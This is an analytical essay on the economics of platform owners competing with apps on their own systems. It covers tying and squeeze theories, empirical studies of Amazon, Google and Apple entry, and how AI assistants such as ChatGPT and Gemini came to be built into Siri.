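The calculation assumes that the rival stays in business. *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) dropped that assumption and revived a theory that many economists had rejected. Suppose that the rival in Choi's example has fixed costs of 50 cents per customer. Without the tie, it earns $1 per customer and can cover them, but with the tie it sells nothing and closes. The company can then raise the price of the bundle from $9 to $20. Compared with selling without the tie, it gives up $1 per customer until the rival closes and gains $10 per customer afterward.

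The tie must also be hard for the company to reverse. If it is only a sales policy, the rival can expect the company to drop it as soon as selling the products separately is more profitable. Whinston's examples of a firmer commitment include designing two components as one product or making an interface incompatible with rivals' products. An assistant built deep into an operating system is closer to these examples than one that is merely preinstalled.

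Whinston found that the Chicago argument holds for products that people use together if the rival's product can never be used without the platform owner's. The owner then profits more by letting the rival in and charging more for its own product. He also found two exceptions, either of which may apply to AI assistants.

In one case, customers can turn to an inferior substitute for the owner's main product. If ChatGPT works as well on a cheap Android phone as on an iPhone, it gives buyers no reason to pay more for the iPhone, so Apple cannot charge for the value ChatGPT adds. A better Siri would give them a reason, because Siri is available only on Apple's devices.

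In the other case, people also use the rival's product outside the platform, and the owner wants that business too. This fits Google better than Apple. Google offers Gemini on the web and on iPhones, where it competes with ChatGPT, so weakening ChatGPT on Android could help Google win customers outside Android. Apple doesn't sell Siri to people who use other companies' phones.

Both exceptions apply only if losing customers on the phone would seriously weaken the rival. That is implausible for ChatGPT but more plausible for a start-up whose users are mostly on one kind of phone. Whinston also found that exclusion typically hurts consumers but has an uncertain effect on total welfare, partly because a market with high fixed costs can have too many companies.

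### Squeezing an app maker without wanting it gone

A platform owner can harm app makers even when it wants them to succeed. *Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets* (Farrell and Katz, 2000) analyzes a market in which one company is the only maker of one component of a system, while several companies compete to make the other. The sole maker, the platform owner in this model, wants the other component to be good and cheap, because the less people pay for it, the more they will pay for the owner's part.

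Suppose a note-taking app is worth $30 to each user, and its closest competitor is free and worth $10. The better app can sell for $20. If the phone maker then releases a free app worth $25, the outside developer can charge only $5. The outside app is still the best and may keep every customer. But each user now gets $25 of value beyond the app's price, up from $10, so the phone maker can raise the price of the phone by $15.

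Farrell and Katz call this an investment squeeze. In a price squeeze, the owner uses its own prices to force down the outside developer's price, and in an exclusionary squeeze it demands a low price in return for access. In their main model, the owner never gains from shutting out a good app. The harm comes earlier, when outside developers invest less in better products because they see that they will not keep the reward.

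In one worked example, two developers each spend money to raise their chance of a successful invention. With the cost parameter set at one half, two independent developers each choose a one-in-three chance. If the platform owner takes over one of them, the owner spends enough for a one-in-two chance, and the remaining independent cuts its spending, which lowers its chance to one in four. The independent's expected profit falls by 44 percent, but the total value the industry creates falls by only 6 percent. App makers' complaints can therefore be entirely justified but a poor guide to how much the public loses.

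The squeeze is a better explanation for free copies than the theory of tying, because it doesn't assume that the platform owner is hostile or plans to monopolise anything. Apple's Sidecar fits this explanation only partly, because Luna Display lost most of its customers instead of keeping them at a lower price.

### Excluding an app that could become a platform

A platform owner has more reason to exclude an app that could one day replace the platform. Carlton and Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, analysed this with two-period models. In the first period, customers need the owner's main product, and a rival can make a better companion to it. In the second, the rival could also bring out its own version of the main product. Developing both costs money, and the rival may find it worthwhile only if it can sell the companion product from the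 start. In that case, the owner can tie its own companion product to the main product in the first period, which takes away the rival's early sales and stops it from bringing out a competing main product.

The owner loses money at first, as the Chicago argument implies, because customers would have paid more for its main product if they could have used the better companion product. It recovers the loss later by keeping its monopoly. This can be worthwhile even if the danger to its monopoly is small. An owner might sensibly give up $1 billion this year to cut the chance of losing a $100 billion business by two percentage points. Waldman has written that the model in some sense formalises the US Justice Department's argument about Microsoft and Netscape.

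Farrell and Weiser say that makers of popular companion products are natural challengers to the platform owner because they know the market and would benefit from a cheaper platform. One of their examples is American television, where Hollywood studios supplied programmes to the networks. After a court struck down rules that had kept the two businesses apart, studios including Warner Brothers and Paramount had their own networks.

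An AI assistant fits this pattern if it could replace the screen of apps as the place where people start. Someone who switches from an iPhone to an Android phone now has to find and set up new apps, and developers write for the iPhone because it has so many customers. If people instead asked an assistant to book a table, and the assistant dealt directly with the restaurant's booking service, the make of phone would matter less. Restaurants and airlines would have more reason to connect to the assistant and less reason to maintain an iPhone app. A new phone that ran the assistant well, perhaps one sold by the assistant's maker, could offer most of what people need at launch.

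But the assistant may still need the phone's apps. If it books a table by operating an iPhone app, or by using actions that apps offer through Apple's API, then a better assistant makes the iPhone more valuable, and Apple has the usual reason to welcome it. Exclusion may also fail, because a model provider that earns enough on the web and on desktop computers can pay for its own device even if Apple excludes it. And if people care enough about a particular assistant to buy a different phone, Apple could lose more than it protects by excluding it.

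Waldman doubts that his own theory explains Apple's control of the App Store. Many other app stores exist, including Samsung's, and Apple's restrictions probably do little to weaken them or the phones that use them. He once consulted for Epic Games, which sued Apple over the store, so he had little inclination to excuse Apple. His objection is weaker for AI assistants, because an assistant might make people care less about which phone they have, whereas another app store still sells apps for a particular phone.

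Under this theory, therefore, Apple has little reason to keep ChatGPT's ordinary chat app off the iPhone but much more reason to withhold the functions that would let ChatGPT act across other apps. An owner worried about privacy would draw the line in roughly the same place, so Apple's behaviour alone is not enough to identify its motive.

### An illustrative calculation

The app maker's and platform owner's decisions depend on each other, as a simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows.

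An app costs K = 50 to build and will earn V = 100 in sales over its life. The store keeps a share t of those sales. With probability p, the owner brings out a competing product once the app has succeeded, and the app then keeps only a share s = 0.2 of its sales. The maker builds the app only if

(1 − t)V(1 − p + ps) ≥ K.

The bracket containing p is the fraction of sales the maker can expect to keep. The maker keeps all of its sales if the owner stays out and a fifth of them if the owner enters.

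If the owner enters, sales of (1 − s)V = 80 move from the app to its own product. The owner was already collecting commission on those sales, so it gains only (1 − s)(1 − t)V. It enters if that gain exceeds the cost of developing its version.

| | Commission of 30% | Commission of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's income if the owner stays out | 70 | 85 |
| Maker's income if the owner enters | 14 | 17 |
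| Maker stops building once the probability of entry passes | about 0.36 | about 0.51 |
| Owner enters if its development cost is below | 56 | 68 |

A lower commission helps the maker and lets it tolerate a greater risk of being copied. It also raises that risk, because the owner gives up less commission by copying the app. If the owner's development cost is 60, the owner stays out at a 30 percent commission, so the maker builds the app and earns 70. At 15 percent, the owner would enter. The maker expects to earn 17 in that case, so it builds nothing and users get no app. The lower rate has this effect only if the owner's cost is between 56 and 68. Above 68, the owner stays out at either rate, and the maker gains 15 from the lower commission.

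Farrell and Weiser describe a related effect, Baxter's Law, named after the official who led the US government's case to break up AT&T. Regulators limited what AT&T could charge for local telephone service, which gave it a reason to seek profits in neighbouring markets, such as equipment, and to keep competitors out of them. A legal limit on an app store's commission could push its owner towards selling its own apps in the same way. The push should be weaker for Apple, because it can still raise the price of an iPhone.

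The calculation assumes that the owner wins every sale the app loses and charges the full price, that the owner's product attracts no new customers, and that phone sales do not change. It also assumes that the maker can estimate p, though real developers can only guess at it.

Platform owners often give their versions away. The owner then earns nothing from app sales and loses its commission on sales of 80, which is 24 at a 30 percent rate and 12 at 15 percent. It enters only if the free product brings in more than that loss plus its development cost by other means, such as selling phones or protecting the platform from a rival. A lower commission still makes entry more attractive. The app's maker is probably worse off, since few people pay for something they can get free. If the maker would lose all its sales, then at a 30 percent commission it stops building once p, the probability that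 the owner enters, passes 0.29.

### Promising restraint

An owner can end up worse off because it is free to copy apps. Suppose an app has sales of 100, the owner takes a 30 percent commission, and developing a copy would cost the owner 40. Once the app exists, the owner earns 30 by leaving it alone and 46 by copying it (80 in sales, plus 6 in commission on the app's remaining sales, minus the 40), so it copies. But a maker who expects this won't build the app, and an owner that needed the app to learn what people wanted then earns nothing. The owner would have earned more by promising not to copy, if the maker had believed the promise.

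The owner has most reason to make the promise before the maker spends its 50, and most reason to break it afterwards. A contract is a poor remedy because an owner can favour its own product through the design of an interface or the timing of a release, and a small developer would struggle to prove that it had done so. Farrell and Katz assume in their model that enforcing such commitments would be prohibitively hard.

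Intel needed other companies to make products that made its processors worth buying. Gawer and Henderson (2007), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, found that Intel knew it could not enter all of these markets itself. The other companies feared, rationally in the researchers' view, that Intel would squeeze them once they had succeeded. According to Imperial College London, the research drew on more than 70 interviews with Intel staff and covered 14 years of decisions.

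Gawer and Henderson emphasise that Intel used its organisational structure and internal processes to convince outside companies that it would hold back from taking their customers. Managers whose job is to sell more processors should have less reason to take an outside company's customers than managers with their own profit target in that company's market. Such a structure is better than a bare promise because outsiders can see it and the company cannot undo it quickly. But a new chief executive can still reorganise the company. Interviews with Intel's staff are also better evidence of what Intel intended than of whether outsiders believed it.

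More drastically, a platform owner can leave the market. Farrell and Weiser suggest that the handheld-computer maker Palm separated its software and hardware businesses partly to reassure the other manufacturers that used its operating system. AT&T may have had a similar reason for spinning off its equipment business, Lucent, which sold to AT&T's competitors. The owners of the major phone systems are unlikely to do this with their assistants, which they see as part of the phone.

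An owner's concern for its reputation helps protect app makers when the owner needs a steady supply of new apps, since developers who see one app maker squeezed may stay away. It protects makers of small utilities better than a company like OpenAI, because copying a hundred small apps frightens many developers for little return, while a general-purpose assistant may be valuable enough to copy despite the damage to the owner's reputation.

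The law can make an owner's promise to keep its platform open firmer, but this can also discourage the owner from opening it at all. American courts have treated a company that closes an open platform more harshly than one that never opened it. Farrell and Weiser imagine an owner that could earn $10 per customer by keeping the apps to itself. Opening the platform would be worth either $6 or $12 per customer, with equal chances, and the owner could only find out which by trying it. The owner should therefore open the platform, and close it again if the value turns out to be $6. If it can never close the platform again, however, opening is worth only $9 on average, so the owner keeps it closed.

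### Banning owners from selling on their own platforms

Some American legislators have proposed banning the largest platforms from competing with the companies they host. Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022) modelled such a ban in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* and found that it can harm consumers and reduce total welfare, even when the owner would otherwise imitate outside products and favour its own. The owner's product gives buyers another choice and puts pressure on outside sellers' prices. A ban removes both benefits, while rules against imitation and favouritism can preserve them.

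Other economists disagree about how often an owner does harm by selling its own products on its platform. Bedre-Defolie and Anderson, in *Online trade platforms*, set out conditions under which this can leave both consumers and outside sellers worse off. Etro (2023), in *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, reviews recent models and concludes that they rarely meet the conditions for harm. Etro has disclosed consulting for Amazon, though his own model has results in both directions. In it, a marketplace that also sells charges a lower commission than one that only hosts if demand for its own products is less sensitive to price, and a higher commission if that demand is more sensitive. Li, Li and Luo (2026), in *Hybrid Platform Competition*, find that competing platforms add their own products mainly to attract buyers and secondarily to displace sellers.

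These models mostly describe shops such as Amazon's, where the owner's main tools are prices, commissions and the order in which products appear. Apple and Google also control what a competing assistant can do on the phone. Banning Siri would deprive iPhone users of an assistant many of them like, while requiring Apple to share the functions Siri uses with competing assistants would let users keep Siri or switch. Such a requirement is harder to write than a ban because, as CERRE points out, someone has to decide which functions the owner must open, to whom, on what technical and commercial conditions, and at what price.

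## What studies of platform owners' entry found

In economic theory, platform owners have reasons both to help and to harm the apps on their systems, so only data can show how much app makers lose. Comparing an app before and after the owner enters its market is not enough to measure that loss, because owners choose which markets to enter. If Apple adds a feature because more people have begun to want it, the same demand may also bring users to competing apps.

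To estimate the effect of a platform owner's entry, researchers compare the affected products with similar ones that the owner did not compete with. For example, if updates to affected apps fall by 8 percent and updates to comparison apps fall by 3 percent, they attribute the remaining 5 percentage points to the owner's entry. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount had the owner not entered.

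### Amazon and its sellers

Amazon sells goods itself and also runs a marketplace for outside sellers. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, sampled 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered in June 2013. By April 2014, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them (3 percent) itself. At that rate, about 17 percent would face competition from Amazon within five years, though the risk was higher for the products most worth selling.

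Amazon was more likely to start selling products with higher prices, more sales and better reviews. It also preferred products that many sellers already stocked, probably because they were easy to obtain. It tended to avoid products whose sellers had to answer many customer questions. Zhu and Liu conclude that Amazon mainly sought profit and was not trying to replace poor products with better ones.

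They then matched each product Amazon had entered with a similar one it had not. Prices were about the same, but outside sellers charged $1.84 more for shipping on average. The products Amazon entered sold more, with sales ranks 57 percent lower (the best seller ranks first). Some of those sales went to Amazon, so they don't show that outside sellers gained. The original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to stop offering a product if Amazon had entered, although more than 40 percent stopped in both groups.

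Amazon had started selling an average of only 1.6 of each affected seller's products, yet these sellers cut their whole range on Amazon by 24.1 percent relative to unaffected sellers. Zhu and Liu think Amazon's entry discouraged them from growing on the platform. Amazon may also have moved into lines of business that these sellers were already leaving.

Zhu and Liu calculated that a hidden difference between the matched products could explain away their product-level results only if it changed the odds of Amazon's entry by between 30 and more than 100 percent, depending on the result. They consider this a high bar, but 30 percent is not very high, since doubling the number of sellers of a product changed the odds by 22 percent in their own data.

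### Android developers who expected Google

Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, tested whether Android developers invest less when they expect Google to compete with them, using Apple's entry into a market as a sign that Google might follow. They found 31 cases between 2007 and 2015 in which Apple had begun competing with iPhone developers. Google entered the same market in 84 percent of them, usually after Apple. Judging by their figures, Google followed in about four in five of the cases where Apple entered first, so Android developers had good reason to worry.

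Wen and Zhu studied three of these markets: flashlights, podcasts, and apps that lock a phone into a single app, like Apple's Guided Access. Developers cut updates to threatened apps, the study's measure of innovation, by 5.1 percent relative to unaffected developers' apps in the same category. They also raised prices by 1.8 percent, apparently to earn what they could before Google entered. But they stayed on Android, where they updated their other apps 4 percent more and released 3 to 10 percent more new ones.

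Developers whose threatened apps were popular instead increased innovation on those apps by 7.8 percent. Wen and Zhu had predicted this because a better app would help its developer compete if Google did not enter the market, or make the company attractive to buy if it did.

An update can be anything from a new function to a corrected spelling mistake, so the number of updates is a rough measure of innovation. The study also covers only three markets, and there is little left to invent in a flashlight app. Wen and Zhu acknowledge that some of the lost work may have been wasteful duplication. The public probably loses little if a developer abandons one of many flashlight apps to make something else, though the developer may earn less in the new market.

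### Photo apps after Google Photos and Instagram

Google released Google Photos in 2015. *Does Platform Owner’s Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2018) studied 6,620 Android apps around the launch and estimated that Google's entry made developers of affected photography apps 9.6 percent more likely to release a major update.

The researchers considered whether developers were racing to keep up with Google, or whether the launch had interested more people in photo apps, giving developers more users and suggestions to work with. The evidence favoured the second explanation. According to Maryland Smith (2019), the number of reviews, which the researchers used to gauge consumers' attention, rose strongly for photo apps after Google's entry. The effect was larger for big developers and those with a varied range of apps.

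These results come from one launch. Google Photos mainly stored and organised pictures, so its users might still want a separate app to edit them. Updates also don't measure income, so a developer who worked harder and earned less would count as a success in this study.

Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and later connected it more closely to its social network. Li and Agarwal (2017), in *Platform Integration and Demand Spillovers in Complementary Markets*, found that people then used Instagram much more to share photos on Facebook. Large competing photo apps also gained users, while small ones lost them. Instagram was already an established app, so the study measures the effect of the closer connection more than the effect of a new product.

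### Apple's 22 entries

*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) examined 22 cases between September 2016 and April 2021 in which Apple began competing with apps on its store. In 10 of them, Apple released a separate app, such as Translate or Measure. In the other 12, it built the function into iOS, such as new features for notes and the camera.

Leyden identified the competitors of each Apple product with a language model that turns an app's description into a list of 384 numbers. Apps with similar descriptions get similar lists, even if the wording differs. Leyden scored every app's similarity to Apple's product, with 1 as the maximum, and counted apps that scored at least 0.6 as competitors. Leyden used the same method to find comparable apps on Google Play. Google had rarely entered the same markets at the same time, so Leyden could use those apps to estimate what would have happened on the App Store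 without Apple's entry.

After Apple entered a market, about 22 percent fewer new outside apps appeared there than a comparison with Google Play would predict. The number of outside apps that left did not change detectably. Familiar stories of "sherlocking" are about companies that lost customers or closed, but this evidence suggests the more common harm is that some apps never appear, and nobody can interview the people who would have made them.

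Many existing apps switched from free to paid, even though Apple's own products were free. The share of free apps fell by 7.6 percentage points in markets where Apple had built the function into iOS, and hardly at all where it had released a separate app. Leyden suggests that Apple's free product attracts users who were previously served by ad-funded apps. The remaining app makers may do better by selling to fewer people who want more than Apple's product offers.

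Apps also collected new ratings faster on average after Apple's entry, a rough sign that more people were using them. But the gain went to apps that differed from Apple's product and faded for its closest competitors.

The draft that Leyden circulated in January 2026 found no statistically significant effect on new apps and did not include the 22 percent figure. The ranges below follow from the standard errors in the two drafts.

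| | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple entries studied | 23 | 22 |
| Which new apps count | In a top-200 list on at least 10% of days | In a top-200 list on at least one day |
| New apps in the sample, both stores | 861 | 4,262 |
| Estimated change in new apps after Apple's entry | −3% | −22% |
| Approximate 95% range | −25% to +27% | −33% to −10% |

The earlier draft's estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 22 percent, so the two results don't contradict each other. Much of the difference probably comes from the small and short-lived apps that the later draft includes. If so, Apple discouraged many minor newcomers, and its effect on serious ones remains uncertain. Leyden also changed some of the dates and categories of Apple's entries between drafts, which may have affected the result.

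The finding on prices may also have a problem. In the January draft, the largest price increases were in three markets that Apple entered with iOS 11 in September 2017, when it also redesigned the App Store. Anything that changed on the App Store but not on Google Play would look like an effect of Apple's entry.

Leyden emphasises how much the effects varied. In the January draft, 68 percent of the estimates for individual markets were not statistically distinguishable from zero, and Leyden argued from this that a general ban on entry would block many entries that do little or no harm. That goes too far, because some markets were so small that even a severe effect could be impossible to detect. The blood-oxygen market, for example, had nine apps on the App Store and four on Google Play. Leyden also followed each market for only nine months after Apple's entry, which may be too short to see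 companies give up.

Google Play is an imperfect comparison if developers respond to Apple's entry by working harder on Google Play. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, 2024) studied Apple's 2017 release of its Files app. According to Leyden's summary, developers who sold only through the App Store put more work into their affected apps, while those on both stores moved effort to Google Play. Leyden repeated the July analysis using only apps available on one store, and the main results held.

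Other studies of many apps at once are more favourable to platform owners. Leyden reports that Jamison and Yu (2026) found that entry by Apple and Google increased downloads of outside apps overall. *App Store Marketplace Competition* (2023) found that outside developers benefited from Apple's apps, but that outside apps had fewer users after Google released its own. The stores' categories are so broad that the averages in these studies can include many apps that never competed with the owner's product.

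### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. A developer who expects Google to release a competing app has a reason to stop improving their own and raise its price. Once Google has launched its product, the developer knows what it does and may benefit from the new interest in the category. This could explain why Wen and Zhu found that updates fell, while Foerderer and colleagues found that they rose. The type of product may matter just as much, since a built-in flashlight gives most people all they need, whereas a new photo service leaves plenty for other apps to do.

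The most consistent finding is that popular apps or large developers did better than small ones. This held in all three studies that compared them, even though the researchers measured different things. People who become interested in photo apps after a launch by Google or Facebook will more easily find the ones that are already well known. A large company can also afford to improve its product. When the category grows, the average app maker may therefore gain while most small ones lose.

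The results also depend on which markets the platform owner enters. Amazon started selling products that were already successful, but Leyden cites work by Halckenhaeusser and colleagues (2026) showing that Apple tended to enter categories with dissatisfied users, little innovation and a few dominant companies. Outside apps in those categories may have had less to lose. Amazon also sold exactly the same goods as its sellers, while no outside app in Leyden's data was a near-copy of Apple's product.

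None of these studies separates the effect of the owner's product from the effect of its control over ranking and access. Zhu and Liu note that Amazon may have displayed its own offers more prominently, which would explain some of its sales. Leyden measures the combined effect of everything Apple did. Most of the apps in these studies could still use the platform after the owner entered, so their modest average losses are a poor guide to what happens when an owner cuts off an app's data, as Twitter did to Meerkat.

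### The kill zone

Some investors say they avoid start-ups whose products are close to those of a large platform owner, an area they call the "kill zone". Lexxion's *Venture capital and antitrust* quotes a partner at New Enterprise Associates, a venture capital firm, who said, "We don't touch anything that comes too close to Facebook, Google or Amazon". It also quotes the managing director of another firm, Menlo Ventures, who didn't think venture capitalists were worried about competition from the big platforms.

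In *Kill Zone*, Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan (2020) studied how venture investment in start-ups changed after Google and Facebook bought similar companies. They examined all nine software companies that Google (seven) and Facebook (two) bought for more than $500 million between 2006 and 2018. For the three years before and after each purchase, they measured early-stage venture investment in similar start-ups as a share of venture investment in all software. In the three years after a purchase, that share fell by more than 40 percent and the relative number of deals fell by more than 20 percent. The falls were much larger than those after 178 big purchases by other software buyers.

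Acquisitions may discourage investment even though many founders hope to sell to Google. The paper's explanation is that outside developers have little reason to adapt their apps to a new platform if they expect Google to buy it soon and absorb its technology. With few apps, the platform attracts few users, so it is worth less on its own and Google can buy it for less. Investors who foresee the lower price put in less money.

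The data give this explanation only limited support. There were only nine acquisitions, and the share of investment going to similar start-ups was already falling before them. Google and Facebook may have bought the leading company just as an area matured. Some start-ups may also have existed only in the hope of being the one that Google bought. Zingales and colleagues checked for this by leaving out the start-ups most like the acquired company, and investment in the rest still fell.

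In a much larger dataset, venture investment instead rose in the short term after acquisitions. The data cover more than 32,000 venture deals in more than 170 parts of the technology industry, and almost 400 acquisitions of start-ups by Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft between 2010 and 2020. Both results could be right if investors see a small purchase as a sign that buyers exist, but a huge one as a sign that the competition has been decided. The larger sample is the better guide to the usual effect of an acquisition, and it does not support the idea of a general kill zone.

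Neither result shows how investors respond when a platform owner copies a start-up's product instead of buying the company. Investors earn money if Google buys their start-up and may lose everything if Google builds the same thing, so copying should discourage them more than acquisitions do. Leyden's finding of a 22 percent fall in new apps is more relevant, but many developers of small apps never seek venture capital.

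### How far the findings carry over to AI

The most recent entry in Leyden's data came 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the results are still relevant to a phone maker that adds an AI function, such as summarising notes, to its operating system. Every user would get the function without installing anything, as with the built-in features in Leyden's study. It is reasonable to expect fewer newcomers and a harder time for the closest substitutes. Size is probably still an advantage too, which favours ChatGPT over a start-up with one function.

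The switch from free to paid apps is less likely to recur among AI companies. An ordinary app costs its maker almost nothing each time someone uses it, so advertising can support a free version. AI application companies pay for every request to a rented model, so many of them already charge users and can't respond to a free competitor by starting to charge.

The harm is harder to see when a market is growing quickly. If use of AI note-taking doubles in the year that Apple adds it to the iPhone, an outside app could gain 30 percent more users and still have lost most of the growth it would otherwise have had. Its founders might not notice, and a researcher could tell only by comparing it with similar apps that Apple's feature did not affect.

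Such a comparison is harder to find for AI. Leyden could use Google Play as a comparison because Apple and Google rarely entered the same market together, but both are now adding AI functions to their phones. When OpenAI adds a function to ChatGPT, it can reach iPhones, Android phones and the web at about the same time, so no store is unaffected. Researchers could compare start-ups whose products closely match the new function with those whose products match it less, or study functions that a company released in some countries months before others.

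## Who becomes the built-in assistant: defaults, placement and the Apple–OpenAI agreement

None of the studies of platform owners' entry could separate the appeal of an owner's product from the advantage of its position on the screen. Search offers better evidence about position, because Google has been paying other companies for placement for about twenty years, and an American court has published much of what Google paid and why. AI companies now want similar positions on phones, but it is less clear who should pay whom.

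### What Google pays for a default

Safari, the iPhone's browser, sends searches to Google unless the user changes a setting. In return, Google pays Apple a share of the advertising revenue from those searches. The payments came to about $20 billion in 2022, and an economist testifying for Google disclosed that Apple's share was 36 percent. In 2021 Google spent $26.3 billion on such placements with browsers, phone makers and mobile networks. These figures emerged from the US government's antitrust case over search, in which Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely through these agreements.

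In 2020 Google estimated that it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on iPhones if Apple made another search engine the default. Nobody has tested that estimate. Bing gets about 80 percent of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, although Google has about 90 percent of the American search market overall. The Edge figure is weak evidence of how much a default matters, because many people who dislike Bing have probably switched to Google's browser, Chrome.

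In an experiment with American desktop users published in 2025, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues made Google's users choose a search engine, and Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point. When the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. Many people whose default was changed to Bing never changed it back. The results show that few people wanted to leave Google but were held back by the effort of switching. A default seems to work mainly on people who don't think about the setting, some of whom end up liking a product they would never have tried.

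This should help a new AI assistant, but the company that makes it may not be able to pay for default placement. A search costs Google very little and often shows an advertisement. A chatbot's answer costs more to produce, and in 2024 ChatGPT had no advertising and most of its users paid nothing. Suppose a default brought OpenAI 100 million new users, 3 percent of them subscribed at $20 a month, and each free user cost $5 a year to serve. Subscriptions would bring in $720 million a year and the free users would cost $485 million. If only 2 percent subscribed, OpenAI would lose $10 million, before paying the app store's commission or the cost of serving subscribers. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company in OpenAI's position could not pay Apple as Google does.

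### What Apple and OpenAI agreed

Apple announced in June 2024 that Siri would pass some requests to ChatGPT, and it released the feature that December as part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Bloomberg reported at the time that neither company was paying the other. Apple considered access to its users at least as valuable as payment. It would also keep its usual commission when they bought a ChatGPT subscription through the iPhone.

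People could use ChatGPT through Siri free and without an account. Apple said it hid their IP addresses and that OpenAI would not store their requests. If they signed in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI's ordinary data policies applied.

OpenAI gave its view of the deal in a court filing that became public on September 23, 2026. According to 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times' report on the filing, OpenAI had expected more subscriptions and a "halo effect" from Apple's promotion and brand. Its executives also worried that Apple would soon look for another AI partner and OpenAI would lose its head start with Apple's users.

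OpenAI asked to be Apple's only partner for two years, but Apple refused. The contract expressly let Apple add other products with similar functions, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026).

The contract made ChatGPT an optional addition to Siri, not a default in the way that Google is Safari's default search engine. MacDailyNews' *OpenAI says Apple’s ChatGPT integration 'dramatically underperformed'* (2026), an English summary of the same Financial Times report, notes that ChatGPT was off until the user completed a multi-step set-up. Even then, Siri answered what it could and offered ChatGPT only for the rest, unless the user asked for ChatGPT by name. The user also had to agree to send the request to an outside company.

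Each such step removes some of the people who passed the one before, so the losses multiply. For example, if half of 100 iPhone owners have a phone new enough for Apple Intelligence, half of those use it, half of those turn on ChatGPT, and half of those ask it something in a given week, about six people are left. If four of them already had the ChatGPT app, OpenAI has gained two users. If ChatGPT had been on by default, the number of weekly users might have doubled.

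### "Dramatically underperforming"

In January 2025, a month after the launch, OpenAI judged that the feature had started slowly and cut its forecast of how many weekly users it would add. OpenAI told the court that by the time xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in August, "it was clear that Apple's integration of ChatGPT was dramatically underperforming", in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’*. It also said that people made very little use of Apple Intelligence as a whole. If so, the set-up steps were only part of the problem, because removing them would have done little for people who had given up on Apple's AI functions or never noticed them.

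OpenAI had good reasons to describe the deal as a failure. It was defending itself against xAI's claim that the deal had given it an illegal advantage, and that claim would be weaker if the deal had brought in little. OpenAI had also fallen out with Apple, and if it sought compensation, it would want to show that the partnership had failed and that Apple was to blame. The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was considering legal action over the partnership, and in July Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that it had stolen trade secrets to speed up its hardware work (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*).

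The reduced forecast is more convincing than the verdict because OpenAI made it seven months before xAI sued, when it had no obvious reason to understate its own prospects. But OpenAI chose what to tell the court, the public version of the documents hides some of the later discussions with Apple, and reports of the filing don't include user numbers. The feature may therefore have done badly only compared with very high expectations.

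ChatGPT's growth outside Siri supports OpenAI's account. The company reported about 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and about 700 million in August 2025. If Siri had brought in a large part of that increase, OpenAI would hardly have been cutting its forecast for Siri.

### Google's model under Apple's name

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's own models on Google's Gemini models. Apple had promised a more capable Siri in June 2024 but failed to deliver it on time. The companies said that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing requests on servers without keeping users' data. Apple released the rebuilt assistant, which it calls Siri AI, with iOS 27 in September 2026.

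Apple seems to be paying Google for the model. Bloomberg reported in November 2025, before the announcement, that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year, about a twentieth of what Google paid Apple for Safari's searches in 2022. Evans had guessed the opposite in 2024, that Apple would take bids from companies wanting to supply the iPhone's assistant.

The company that ends up with the customer seems to pay the other. When someone searches in Safari, Google gets a visitor it can show advertisements to, so Google pays Apple. When a Gemini model helps Siri answer a question, Apple keeps the customer and Google supplies a component, so Apple pays Google. ChatGPT's place in Siri had features of both cases. OpenAI could win subscribers and Apple could offer answers that Siri could not give, so neither paid the other.

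Siri brought Google far more use than it ever brought OpenAI, because people who use the new Siri don't have to turn Gemini on first. But they see Apple's name. If Apple replaced Gemini in a few years with another company's model or its own, most users might not notice, and Google would have no account or conversation history to help keep them. OpenAI got less traffic from Siri, but its position there was better for building a product that people would look for on their next phone.

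### xAI's case against Apple and OpenAI

xAI makes a chatbot called Grok. It and its sister company X Corp, which runs the social network once called Twitter, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, in August 2025. The 61-page complaint came two weeks after Musk had threatened Apple over ChatGPT's place in its App Store rankings, according to PBS's *Elon Musk sues Apple and OpenAI alleging they are stifling AI competition*. The companies wanted billions of dollars in damages.

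They accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. The chatbot claim was mainly about prompts, the requests people type or speak. xAI argued that linking ChatGPT to Siri gave OpenAI exclusive access to billions of prompts (Belanger, 2025, *OpenAI mocks Musk's math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration*). It said OpenAI could use them to train better models, which would attract more users and more prompts, while Grok fell further behind.

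The smartphone claim resembles Carlton and Waldman's theory of a company that excludes a product that might replace its own. xAI argued that Apple feared "super apps", which use AI to do the work of many apps and so make the choice of phone matter less. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, had given this idea some support in May 2025, when he testified in the Google search case that people might not need an iPhone in ten years.

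But ChatGPT was a strange choice of partner if Apple wanted to keep assistants from weakening the iPhone. It was the most popular chatbot and so the most likely to become such a super app, far more likely than Grok. xAI's best reply is that Apple let ChatGPT in on Apple's terms, as a service Siri could send questions to, and so got ChatGPT's answers without giving it control of the phone. That would explain ChatGPT's modest role in Siri, but it would also make OpenAI partly a victim of the arrangement, which does not fit well with a conspiracy.

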